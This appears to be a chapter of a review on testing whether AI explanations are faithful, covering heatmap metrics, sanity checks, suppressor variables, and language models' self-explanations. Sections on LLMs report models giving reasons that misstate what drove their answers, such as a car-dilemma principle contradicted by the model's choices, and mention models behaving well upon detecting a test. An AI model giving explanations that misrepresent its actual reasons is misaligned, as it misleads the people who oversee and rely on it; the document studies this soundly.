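To check stability, a researcher adds faint noise to a scan, confirms that the classifier's output is nearly the same, and measures how much the heatmap has changed. *XAI-Units* (2025) gives max-sensitivity, the largest change found over many small alterations, as a measure of robustness. A good result is weak evidence, because a method that produced the same heatmap for every scan would get a perfect score. A bad result is more informative, because the two heatmaps would lead a reader to different explanations of almost the same prediction, as when invisible noise moves the highlighted region from the tumour to the empty glass.

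User studies measure how explanations affect people. In Ud Din and colleagues' review, 41 of the 51 studies assessed whether clinicians understood the explanations, often by asking them to rate how clear the explanations were. Thirty-six assessed the effect on diagnosis, but only six were explicitly designed to measure whether explanations make clinicians more or less likely to accept wrong predictions.

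The measured benefit of an explanation depends on what it is compared with. In one study, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans on their own, then with a model's prediction, and then with the prediction and a heatmap. Their accuracy was 82.5%, 87.7% and 88.5%. The last increase was not statistically significant. If the researchers had compared only the first and last conditions, they would have found a gain of six points and might have credited it to the explanation, though almost all of it came from the prediction.

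Longo, Brcic and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0*, criticise studies with humans for poor reproducibility and inappropriate statistics. Biecek and Samek question whether such studies are always needed. If a developer uses heatmaps only to find faults in a model, the model's users never see them, so their opinion of the heatmaps is irrelevant. Suh and colleagues, by contrast, consider human testing the gold standard for any claim that a system is explainable. Both positions are reasonable because they concern different claims. A study with radiologists is needed to show that a heatmap helps them, but it is neither necessary nor sufficient to show what the model responds to.

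### Do the metrics agree?

Metrics that measure faithfulness well should rank explanation methods in much the same order, but Tomsett and colleagues found that several popular metrics correlated only weakly. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) summarises their result as showing that the method one metric ranks highest is often the one another ranks lowest.

More recent evidence is only a little better. *DocXEval* (2026) compared how different faithfulness metrics ranked explanation methods for models that read documents. The rankings from one metric correlated with those from others at about 0.5 to 0.65, where 1 is perfect agreement. Two metrics showed no correlation with the rest and were also unreliable at telling the methods apart.

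Even metrics that work as intended can disagree. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove that any two of three well-known metrics can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. Two of the three, sufficiency and comprehensiveness, come from work on text. Sufficiency measures how far the model's score falls when only the highlighted part remains, so a small fall is good. Comprehensiveness measures the fall when the highlighted part is removed, and here a larger fall is better.

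A made-up classifier shows how they can differ. It starts from a score of 0.10, adds 0.50 if it detects at least one tumour, and adds 0.30 if it detects immune cells. A scan with two separate tumours and a group of immune cells scores 0.90. One explanation highlights the left tumour, and the other highlights the immune cells.

| | Left tumour highlighted | Immune cells highlighted | Better explanation |
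|---|---|---|---|
| Fall when only this part remains (sufficiency) | 0.30 | 0.50 | Left tumour |
| Fall when this part is removed (comprehensiveness) | 0 | 0.30 | Immune cells |

Removing the left tumour doesn't change the score because the right one is still there. Both metrics are correct. The left tumour alone produces a higher score than the immune cells alone, but removing the immune cells lowers the score more.

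The third metric, infidelity, treats the numbers in an explanation as forecasts:

**infidelity = average of (forecast fall in the score − actual fall)²**

The average covers many ways of altering the input. In this example, the Shapley values are 0.25 for each tumour and 0.30 for the immune cells. If someone removes the left tumour, the forecast fall is 0.25 but the actual fall is 0, so the squared error is about 0.06. The Shapley values are correct, but the forecast is wrong because they split the credit for a joint effect between the two tumours.

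Shanklin and colleagues conclude that requiring an explanation to be "faithful" is not enough. Someone also has to decide what the explanation claims about the model, which comparisons are relevant to that claim, and how to combine the results. They examine the notices that US lenders must send to rejected applicants, and find that the legal setting justifies some of these choices and leaves others open.

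With so many metrics available, a researcher could also try several and report only the one on which a new method does best. The result would be as weak as the evidence from the heatmap interpreter who had a story for every pattern. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* recommends using several metrics and reporting where they disagree. A stronger safeguard would be to choose the metric before seeing the results, based on the claim being tested.

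A claim in words makes that choice easier. In *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022) imagine a classifier that labels a picture "savannah", with the explanation that it contains a zebra. If the explanation is right, other pictures with zebras should also get the label "savannah". They measure the share that do and also call it sufficiency, although it differs from the measure above. If 150 of 200 other zebra pictures get the label, the share is 0.75. The figure depends on which pictures are used, so a good result in one setting may not carry over to another.

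This check uses whole, natural pictures, and the explanation can fail it. But someone must be able to tell whether an explanation applies to a new picture, which is easy when the explanation is "contains a zebra". For methods such as LIME and SHAP, which score the importance of features, Dasgupta and colleagues found it too unclear which inputs an explanation applies to, so they measured only whether inputs with the same explanation get the same prediction. SHAP passes this easier check perfectly because its values always add up to the prediction minus a fixed constant.

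## Do explanation methods pass tests where the right answer is known?

When two metrics give conflicting scores for a heatmap, researchers have no known correct explanation of the classifier to check it against. Schuster and Boge (2025) call this the ground-truth problem in *How can we trust opaque systems?* Researchers get around it by creating test cases where they know part of the answer in advance. For example, they can deliberately damage a network, so that its heatmap should change, or create data in which only certain features carry information about the label.

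### Scrambling the network

Everything a network has learned is held in its weights, the parameters it acquires in training. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) made a heatmap for an image, replaced the weights with random numbers, and made the heatmap again. If the two maps are nearly the same, the first cannot have been showing what the network learned. They randomized the layers cumulatively, from the output back towards the input, and measured after each step how similar the map still was to the original.

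In a second version of the test, they shuffled the training labels and trained a network until it reproduced more than 95% of them. Such a network has memorised its training images and can only guess on new ones. If a heatmap of a CT scan stays the same when the network is retrained on randomly assigned diagnoses, it explains nothing about how scans relate to diagnoses.

| Method | How it makes the map | When the weights were scrambled |
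|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Measures how much the score would change if each pixel changed slightly | The map changed |
| Grad-CAM | Adds up weighted grids from the last convolutional layer | The map changed |
| Guided Backpropagation | Computes the gradient but sets negative values to zero on the way back through the network | The map hardly changed |
| Guided Grad-CAM | Multiplies the Grad-CAM map by the Guided Backpropagation map | The map hardly changed |
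| Integrated Gradients | Adds up gradients between a blank image and the real one, then multiplies by the difference between the two | The outline stayed, but the signs changed |

A person could still make out the bird from the photograph in the Integrated Gradients map after the researchers had randomized several blocks of layers. But the map no longer matched the original map in which pixels counted for the label and which counted against it. Integrated Gradients multiplies the gradients by the image, so the image remains visible in the map even when the gradients are random.

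Adebayo and colleagues also ran an edge detector, a standard program that marks sharp changes in brightness and uses no trained model. Its output looked very similar to some of the heatmaps. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, point out that edges also draw people's attention, so a map of edges tends to look sensible to people even if it has nothing to do with the model.

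### Objections to the scrambling test

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) argues that some failures came from the choice of pictures. One data set consisted of single handwritten digits on an empty background. An untrained network may respond to the digit because there is nothing else in the picture. If it does, even a perfect method would produce similar maps before and after the scrambling.

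They therefore made pictures of two things, only one of which decided the label. In one set, each picture combined a photograph from one group of classes, such as an espresso, with a photograph from another, such as a baboon, and the label was always the class from the first group. Guided Backpropagation highlighted only the espresso for the trained network, but both photographs for an untrained one. The method therefore passed this test, although it had failed the original one. The evidence is a set of example maps, so it shows that the method can succeed, but not how often.

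A more damaging objection is that the scrambling test favours noisy methods, such as gradients. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) prove that a map of random dots would get nearly the best possible score, because two sets of random dots have nothing in common. When they blurred out the highlighted regions instead, Guided Backpropagation and several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation did much better than the gradient methods that had scored higher in the scrambling test.

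Binder and colleagues also explain why scrambling a model's upper layers should sometimes leave a faithful map much the same. The lower layers stay intact, and if they do not respond to the flat surface of a lake, the layers above them cannot respond to it either. A faithful map will therefore mark the lake as unimportant both before and after the scrambling.

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, changed the test in two ways to meet these objections. One version averages each map over 50 slightly noisy copies of the image before comparing it with the other, which removes much of the random speckle. The other scrambles the whole network and measures how much more disordered the map becomes:

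**score = (disorder after scrambling − disorder before) ÷ disorder before**

Disorder here means the entropy of the map's values, which is high when the values are spread evenly over their range. If the entropy rises from 2.0 to 2.5, the score is 0.25. Hedström and colleagues compared ten methods on four combinations of network and data set. No method was consistently best, and none of the maps became as disordered as a purely random one.

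Researchers still use the 2018 procedure on newer kinds of network. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to a vision transformer, which processes an image as a set of patches. The maps changed a great deal, which the paper takes as a sign that the highlighted regions are "indeed what the model sees". That conclusion is too strong, because random dots would have changed just as much. The test can reveal that a map ignores the network's weights, but a map that depends on them can still be wrong.

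### An explanation can be true of the model and false of the world

With synthetic data, the researcher decides which features carry information. For example, the images in *XAI-TRIS* (2023) contain tetrominoes, the four-square shapes from Tetris, and their location is the correct explanation. Tests like this have revealed a problem that scrambling a model's weights could not.

A suppressor is a feature that has no association with the label but still improves predictions, because the model can use it to remove noise from another feature. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) gives a small example in which the label y is 1 or −1. The first feature is the label plus noise, x1 = y + d, and the second is the noise alone, x2 = d, so x1 − x2 equals y.

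Suppose the disturbance is 0 or 2, and that it is unrelated to the label, so that four cases are equally common:

| Label y | Disturbance d | x1 | x2 | x1 − x2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| −1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | −1 |

Knowing x2 alone doesn't help predict the label, because each value of x2 occurs equally often with each label. A prediction from x1 alone is certain when x1 is 3 or −1 but a guess when x1 is 1, so it is right 75% of the time on average. Subtracting x2 from x1 raises this to 100%.

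If the features are treated as independent, each feature's Shapley value is its weight times the result of its value minus its average. Both averages are 1. In the last row, x1 therefore gets 1 × (1 − 1) = 0 and x2 gets −1 × (2 − 1) = −1, so all the credit for the prediction goes to x2.

This is defensible as an account of the model, because changing x2 while keeping x1 fixed changes the output. But a reader could easily conclude that a high x2 indicates the label −1, which is false because half the cases with a high x2 have the label 1.

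*Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) gives a medical example. Suppose a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age. Blood pressure normally rises with age, so a model can make better use of a patient's reading if it adjusts for age. An explanation method may then rate age as important to the prediction, and a doctor could wrongly conclude that older people are more likely to have the disease.

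Haufe and colleagues doubt that we should even say the model "uses" a feature like x2. If the disturbance changes, x1 and x2 change together and the output, x1 − x2, stays the same. The output changes only when one feature changes without the other. "The model uses x2" is therefore too vague to test unless we specify which change we mean.

Haufe and colleagues list many methods that assign importance to suppressors, including gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation, LIME, Integrated Gradients, counterfactual inputs and Shapley values, although the result for Shapley values may depend on how the software handles missing features. If several of these methods assign importance to x2, that is not evidence that x2 is related to the label. Schuster and Boge make the general point that methods can give the same explanation and all be wrong. A deletion test would not reveal the mistake either,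 because replacing x2 with its average of 1 lowers the rule's accuracy from 100% to 75%, which makes x2 look important.

Using a model that people can read does not help either. Rudin recommends such models for important decisions, and x1 − x2 is about as readable as a model can be. But readers cannot tell from its weights that x2 is unrelated to the label, so they have to examine the data.

*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) reports that many popular methods did poorly on synthetic data containing suppressors, which are features that a model uses even though they are not themselves associated with the label. The benchmark counts only features associated with the label as important, so a method that correctly lists everything in the model's formula gets a lower score. This scoring suits a biologist looking for signs of disease, but a developer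 who wants to remove unused inputs needs the list to include suppressors because the model uses them.

A method called Pattern, designed for the biologist, compares the model's output with each feature separately. Here the output goes up and down with x1 but not with x2, so Pattern credits only x1. A developer who removed x2 because of this result would reduce the model's accuracy by a quarter. Haufe and colleagues conclude that researchers should define the question an explanation is meant to answer before they design a method for it.

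The same ambiguity affects checks for discrimination. If a hiring model gives weight to an applicant's sex, the weight alone does not show whether the model is favouring one sex or correcting another feature that differs between the sexes for reasons unrelated to the job.

### What the impossibility theorem rules out

Even a user who cares only about the model can't assume that a positive Shapley value for income means a higher income would raise the applicant's score. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove this in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*.

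If a lending model's only input is income, the Shapley value of income is the applicant's score minus the average score of a comparison group, called the baseline. Two models might each give 0.6 to an applicant who earns £30,000 and an average of 0.4 to the group, so income has a Shapley value of 0.2 in both. Yet a rise in income to £31,000 could raise the applicant's score to 0.7 in one model and lower it to 0.5 in the other. The Shapley values are the same because they depend on the scores of people with incomes far from the applicant's, which can offset any difference between the models near £30,000.

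The theorem covers methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if the values it assigns to all the features add up to the difference between the prediction and the baseline average. It is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, the value it assigns to a feature depends only on that feature's function. Shapley values, as the SHAP software computes them, and Integrated Gradients have both properties.

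There are also two assumptions about the setting. The baseline must include values outside the range the user is asking about, as a comparison group almost always does. And the models in question must be flexible enough to behave in one way near the applicant and bend freely elsewhere, which neural networks of moderate size can do. Given these assumptions, no way of reading the values can guarantee a better result than guessing:

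**sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1**

Sensitivity is the chance that a method detects a behaviour the model has, and specificity is the chance that it correctly reports a behaviour as absent. Each is calculated for the model on which the method does worst. Guessing by coin toss gives 0.5 for both.

Bilodeau and colleagues apply the theorem to a published analysis of cancer trials, whose researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on a measure of patients' survival. A value of zero does not in general mean this, so the Shapley values could not establish the researchers' conclusion, though the theorem does not show that it was wrong.

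The result is about the worst case, and training might seldom produce such models. To test this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight standard data sets and used several methods to predict what would happen when one feature changed by up to 10% of its range. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing in almost every experiment. On tabular data, gradients and LIME sometimes did much better. On images, all the methods were close to guessing. However, each feature in the image experiments was a single pixel, so the results are weaker evidence about whole regions of a heatmap, which are what a doctor looks at.

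The theorem does not rule out every way of learning how a model behaves. If the model is a simple weighted sum, all these methods recover its behaviour. Gradients correctly show the effect of a sufficiently small change. Anyone who can run the model can also test a claim directly, without a heatmap, by changing the feature many times and recording the output. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs would be enough to check whether a model responds to a ten-pixel watermark, with no false alarms and a better than 90% chance of detecting a response. The calculation assumes a limit on how fast the output can change.

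### Heatmaps against radiologists

Radiologists can mark where disease appears in a medical image, which provides another kind of known answer. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2022) used such marks to compare heatmaps from seven methods with human readers on ten common findings. All seven methods consistently did worse than the radiologists, as Ridley reported in *Solving the 'black box'*.

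For Grad-CAM, the gap was widest on findings that were small or had complicated shapes. Its coarse grid may be partly responsible, since it cannot follow a small, irregular outline regardless of what the network responds to. Grad-CAM also located disease less accurately when the model was less confident, which is when a doctor might most want help.

A heatmap that scores poorly against an outline may still be faithful to the model, but a doctor should not rely on it to find the disease.

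*Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* (2026) reports much better scores. Its Grad-CAM maps had an average intersection over union of 0.72 with radiologists' outlines on 912 images, and the hottest point fell inside the lesion 91% of the time. The few lesions the maps missed were mostly very faint or less than 3 millimetres across, which fits the pattern in the chest X-rays. The scans, the disease and the network were all different from those tested in 2022, so these figures do not show that Grad-CAM has improved since then. The radiologists' accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9% when they had the heatmaps, but they had already read each scan once without them, so the second look may account for some of the gain.

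Clinicians reviewed 100 heatmaps from *PulmoX-Net*, a chest X-ray classifier, and judged that 95 corresponded at least partly to the expected abnormality. All 100 came from X-rays that the model had classified correctly, so the review didn't cover heatmaps from X-rays it got wrong.

Results were less favourable for electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity. *Signal or noise?* compared heatmaps from networks that differed only in the random numbers used to start their training. All the networks were accurate, but the correlation between their heatmaps averaged only 0.52. It was 0.57 even for normal heart rhythm, where only a few parts of the recording should matter. The networks may rely on different parts of the heartbeat, so each heatmap could be right about its own network. But anyone who used a single heatmap to learn about the heart could have reached a different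 conclusion by training the network again.

### What a pass allows

If Grad-CAM passes the scrambling test on the tissue classifier, that removes the worry that its heatmap would have looked the same whatever the classifier had learned. Someone planning to use Guided Backpropagation would have more reason to check, because it failed the test in 2018. That failure would not prove that its map of this slide is wrong, since Guided Backpropagation correctly picked out the espresso.

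A known-answer test closer to the real task would be more informative. Haufe and colleagues describe one in which researchers added artificial lesions to brain scans and trained networks to classify them. With tissue slides, a researcher could add a mark that decides the label, train a network of the same design, and count how often Grad-CAM highlights the mark. If it highlights the mark on 95 slides out of 100, that is a good reason to look first at the areas it highlights on a real slide. The success rate may be different for the network in the clinic, because that network learned from different labels and real tumours are less distinct than added marks. The test also does not show which five maps in a hundred are wrong.

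Even when a map marks the right region, it doesn't show whether the classifier responds to the tumour there or to its brightness. Finding out still requires a test on new inputs.

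## Can an explanation predict what a model will do on new inputs?

If an explanation is true of a model, people who know the explanation should be better at predicting the model's output on new inputs. To test this, researchers give an observer the explanation and a new input and ask what the model will output. They then compare the observer's accuracy with that of another observer who has the same information except for the explanation. Researchers need this comparison because an observer may predict accurately without the explanation. For example, a pathologist who knows that a tissue classifier is usually right can predict most of its outputs just by looking for a tumour.

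Researchers usually call this property simulatability. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) distinguishes two tests of it. In forward simulation, the observer predicts the output for an input from that input and its explanation. In counterfactual simulation, the observer sees one input with its output and explanation, then predicts the output for an altered input. Forward simulation is easier to pass by accident, because an explanation such as "the muzzle looks like a wolf's" reveals the output.

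Heatmaps have done poorly on this kind of test. Leavitt and Morcos cite a 2017 experiment by Chandrasekaran and colleagues in which heatmaps did not improve people's predictions of how a network would answer questions about pictures. In a 2020 study by Alqaraawi and colleagues, heatmaps helped people only slightly to predict a network's output on new images. An explanation in words should be easier to apply to a new input, and language models write such explanations on request.

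### Language models' explanations of their own answers

A large language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, can answer a question and then give a reason for its answer. The reason is more generated text, so it may not describe what determined the answer.

In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested the explanations of 18 language models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. They turned seven public data sets into questions with two possible answers. The data sets covered heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer recurrence, income, staff leaving a company, responses to bank marketing, and moral dilemmas in which a car must hit one of two groups.

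Mayne and colleagues paired each question with a related one for which the explanation should help predict the model's answer. In earlier studies, researchers had inserted random words or asked a language model to invent variations, which could produce patients who made no medical sense. Mayne's team instead searched the same data set for another record that differed in at most two features, such as a patient's age group and type of chest pain. They built the pairs of moral dilemmas separately. They used 7,000 pairs of questions, 1,000 from each data set.

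The observers were five language models, four of which were also among the 18 tested. Each saw the original question, the model's answer and the related question, and predicted the model's answer to the related question. It made one prediction without the explanation and one with it. Because an observer who is already accurate has less room to improve, Mayne and colleagues divided the gain by the largest gain possible:

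**normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)**

For GPT-5.2, explanations raised prediction accuracy from 72.5% to 82.1%, a gain of 9.6 of the possible 27.5 points, or about 35%. A gain of 100% would mean perfect prediction, and a negative value would mean the explanations made predictions worse.

| Model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Normalised gain | Pairs on which all five observers were wrong despite the explanation |
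|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B (the smallest tested) | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% | 15.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 34.9% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% | 7.8% |

The explanations helped for all 18 models, by between 3.8 and 10.8 points. Some of the remaining errors were unavoidable because the models did not always give the same answer to the same question. For Qwen 3 32B, an observer who knew the model's most likely answer to every question would have reached a normalised gain of 77.8%. The explanations gave only 35.6%, so most of the shortfall did not come from randomness.

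### Where the gain comes from

These results show that the explanations were useful, but they could have been useful without describing the model's own reasons. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The normalised gain fell from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 models and from 35.0% to 33.2% for the Gemma 3 models, with similar falls in the other three families. They concluded that a model has some information about itself that outsiders lack.

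The gain consistently fell when another model wrote the explanation, but about nine tenths of it remained. This may be because models trained on similar text rely on similar features, so one model's explanation predicts another's behaviour fairly well.

Explanations also reduce observers' tendency to predict changes that don't happen. When a model gave the same answer to both questions, observers without the explanation wrongly predicted a change between 17% and 39% of the time. With the explanation, this fell to between 12% and 20%. Mayne and colleagues rightly count this as a benefit of explanations, but any text that made the first answer sound well supported might have had some of the same effect, even if it wasn't true of the model.

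The size of the gain also depends on the observer. Explanations raised Qwen 3 32B's accuracy as an observer from 65.0% to 76.9%. Gemini 3 Flash, which was more accurate to begin with, improved less, from 79.4% to 84.2%. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) found the same pattern with general-knowledge questions, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop. Explanations raised a weaker language model's accuracy by about 30 points and a stronger one's by about 15.

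Hong and Roth also found that the gain depends on how researchers alter the question. When they added relevant facts to the question, the stronger observer did better even without an explanation, so the explanation had less to add. Explanations also helped human observers. But people saw them only in a second round, so some of their improvement may have come from considering the question again.

### When the explanations mislead

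In 6% to 15% of pairs, depending on the model, all five observers made the wrong prediction after reading the explanation. Mayne and colleagues call these explanations "highly misleading", which is a little too strong because the count includes pairs that the observers would have got wrong even without the explanation.

In one example, the model's explanation is clearly misleading. In a moral dilemma, a car would kill four men if it went straight on and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight on, explaining that because the numbers were equal, it followed the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve into the men. The second choice contradicts the stated principle, but both choices fit a preference for sparing women. Claude Opus 4.5 did the same on this pair.

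Explanations were least useful on the moral dilemmas, with an average normalised gain of 6.0%, compared with 42.8% on the diabetes questions. For Gemma 3 12B, the gain on the dilemmas was −30.4%, so observers predicted its answers less accurately with its explanations than without them.

In the breast cancer data, observers were 1.83 times as likely to be misled when the two patients differed in whether they had received radiation therapy. A difference in how malignant the tumour was, the feature that most influenced the answers, did not raise the rate. A doctor therefore could not assume that the explanations were equally reliable about every feature of a patient.

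### Causes that the explanations leave out

Other researchers add a cue to a question, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B", and then remove it. If the model's answer changes, the cue influenced it, and an accurate explanation should mention it. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, trace much of the concern about language models' explanations to a 2023 paper by Turpin and colleagues, which showed that a model can interpret evidence selectively in its written reasoning to support an answer that something else in the prompt had apparently already determined.

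Hase and Potts tried to train this fault away by rewarding reasoning that let another language model, the observer, predict the answer to the altered question. With planted cues, training raised the observer's score by 35 points, on a scale that counts both missed cues and false alarms. With ordinary related questions, it raised accuracy by only 2 points. The improvement also didn't carry over to cues that pointed away from an answer instead of toward it. Training can therefore make a model much better at reporting one kind of influence without making its explanations much more informative in general.

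Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, looked for causes that nobody had planted. They collected odd responses to real users' requests and had a language model investigate each one by editing the prompt and rerunning the original model. For example, Gemma 3 27B stated that a short computer function returned numbers from 2 to 9, when it returns 2 to 11. The function's inputs were called "max" and "min", but the code does not use them as a maximum and a minimum. If these names caused the mistake, renaming the inputs should prevent it. Gemma made the mistake in 26 of 30 responses with the original names, and in 1 of 30 after the researchers changed the names to "a" and "b".

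They also asked models whether removing a planted cue would change their answer. Without special training, Qwen3-8B answered yes almost every time, whether or not the cue had mattered. The much larger Qwen3.5-397B nearly always answered no. The answers therefore gave almost no information about the cue's effect. This is a worse result than Mayne and colleagues found, but the task was different. Mayne and colleagues had models write freely about features they had been asked to consider, such as age and blood pressure. A model's explanation may be less reliable about something that is not supposed to matter, such as a stranger's opinion in the prompt.

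Training the models on tens of thousands of experiments greatly improved their yes-or-no predictions about themselves, but training them to write explanations had mixed results. The new explanations helped weak observers but misled strong ones, because they contained confident, specific predictions that were often wrong.

The two studies also disagree on whether models have special knowledge of themselves. Karvonen and colleagues trained two small models on the same data about one of them, and the model the data described did no better than the other. They could not explain why another group had found an advantage with the same pair of models on planted cues. Both studies suggest that any advantage is small.

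### Descriptions of single neurons

Researchers also write explanations of a network's parts. A neuron in a language model is a unit that produces a number, its activation, for each word or piece of a word the model reads. The simplest way to learn what a neuron responds to is to collect the sentences that activate it most and look for something they share.

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed that an explanation based on one data set can fail on others. They examined the sentences from one data set that most activated neuron 221 in the last layer of BERT, an early language model. These sentences had a clear pattern, which the neuron seemed to encode. In other data sets, the sentences that activated the neuron most had different patterns. *Interpretability in Activation Space Analysis of Transformers* (2023) reports an average of 2.5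 distinct patterns per neuron across four data sets.

Bolukbasi and colleagues called this an interpretability illusion. They attributed it partly to the geometry of BERT's internal values and partly to the data, since each collection of text contains only a narrow range of possible English sentences. As with the cow classifier, the mistake shows up only on a different kind of data, so they recommended testing such claims on several data sets.

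In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to write a description of each neuron. To test each description, they gave a language model only the description and some text, and used it to predict the neuron's activation for each word. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation.

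Suppose the description is "days of the week":

| Word | They | left | on | Tuesday | morning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual activation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 2 |
| Predicted activation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

The correlation is about 0.97. If the description were "pronouns" and the predictions were 10 for "They" and 0 for the rest, the correlation would be about −0.32.

OpenAI's project used GPT-4 to describe all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2, an older language model. OpenAI acknowledged in its announcement that GPT-4 still wrote worse descriptions than people did. A later paper, *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023), examined the 0.6% of descriptions that GPT-4 rated highest. The neurons responded in 64% of the cases where these descriptions implied they would, and the descriptions covered only half of the cases in which the neurons responded.

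### What current scores measure

Many researchers now describe features instead of neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a model's internal values as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers hope that each feature has one clear meaning.

van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, scored descriptions of such features in a small language model, Pythia-160M, on four collections of text. The average correlation between predicted and actual activations ranged from 0.57 to 0.71. On an easier task, telling passages that activate a feature from passages that do not, the average score was between 0.66 and 0.69, where 0.5 is guessing.

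These averages were fairly stable, but the scores of individual features were not. When the researchers drew a new random sample of passages from the same text, the ten features with the highest correlations overlapped with the previous top ten no more than expected by chance. Using the scores to pick the best-understood features would therefore have been almost random. Rewording the descriptions changed these correlations much less, so the instability came mainly from the choice of passages.

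How well an explanation predicts also depends on the design of the model being described. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) presents a language model designed to be readable. GPT-4o-mini described 100 of the model's neurons and used the descriptions to predict whether new passages would activate them, with 87% accuracy. For comparable ordinary models, the accuracy was between 57% and 67%.

High scores can also come from the way researchers build the test. In one popular test, called fuzzing, a language model reads a description and a passage with some words marked, and decides whether the marked words fit the description. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined 1,001 runs of this test on features of GPT-2. The software marked an average of 1.9 words or word pieces in passages that activated the feature, and 3.6 in the others. A rule that only counted the marks, and was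 given the number to expect in passages that did not activate the feature, was right 97% of the time, compared with 84% for the language models that read the descriptions.

The rule had an unfair advantage because it was given the number of marks to expect. A version without this number still scored 90% on 500 new GPT-2 features, compared with 84% for the language models, although the comparison was inconclusive for a newer model. A score of 84% is weak evidence for a description when a rule that does not use the description scores higher. Chen does not claim that the language models were counting marks, or that published rankings of features are wrong.

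Chen recommends reporting each score alongside the score that the best rule that ignores the description gets on the same passages. In Chen's view, a score is evidence for a description only if it beats every such rule and loses that lead when the descriptions are shuffled among features. On ordinary passages without these clues, the average correlation was 0.33 with the right descriptions and 0.01 with shuffled ones. The descriptions therefore contained information about the features, though much less than a perfect description would.

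A description can also predict a feature's activations without helping anyone predict what the model will do. Karvonen and colleagues tested this with their collection of edited prompts. A language model acting as an observer read a conversation and a proposed edit, then estimated the probability that the edit would substantially change the behaviour in question. In some conditions, it could consult one of three tools that read the model's internal values. The tools were a sparse autoencoder with a description of each feature, a natural-language autoencoder that wrote free-form descriptions of the values, and an activation oracle that answered questions about them.

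The table gives the results for Gemma 3 27B as AUROC, the chance that the observer gave a higher probability to an edit that mattered than to one that did not.

| What the observer had | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The conversation only | 0.819 | 0.793 | 0.814 |
| Also an activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.784 | 0.810 |
| Also a natural-language autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.654 | 0.808 |
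| Also a sparse autoencoder | 0.809 | 0.746 | 0.812 |

None of the tools helped any of the observers, and two made Gemini 3.1 Pro considerably worse. The tools' output usually mentioned both the feature the edit changed and the behaviour, but hardly ever connected them. Karvonen and colleagues looked at 479 cases where the feature caused the behaviour, and found that the natural-language autoencoder's output contained an explicit statement of this in only 3.

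The same kinds of tool have helped researchers discover behaviours that others had deliberately trained into a model. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that such training leaves unusual traces, whereas the cause of an ordinary mistake is already in the prompt. They also point out that anyone who can run the model could try the edit directly. The tools matter most for questions that no edit can settle, such as whether a model behaved well because it had detected a test, but the results give little reason to trust the tools on those questions.

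### Testing a claim by changing a component

Leavitt and Morcos argued in 2020 that research on the insides of neural networks relied too much on intuition. Researchers often showed a striking picture of what a neuron responds to without testing whether the picture was typical of the neuron, or whether the neuron made any difference to the network. One of their examples, from Ferenc Huszár, is a neuron that responds to random static. Software that searches for the neuron's ideal input might produce a plain grey square, which looks nothing like the images that activate the neuron most. Leavitt and Morcos wanted researchers to keep using intuition, but to turn it into hypotheses and state clearly which results would count for and against each one.

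Researchers can directly test whether a component matters by changing it. Suppose someone claims that a neuron carries the day of the week. A researcher gives the model the sentence "If today is Friday, tomorrow is" and records the neuron's activation. The researcher then changes "Friday" to "Monday", runs the model again, and replaces the neuron's activation with the recorded one. If the claim is right, the model's answer should shift from "Tuesday" towards "Saturday". If the answer stays the same, the neuron may have nothing to do with days, or other neurons may carry the same information and make up for the change.

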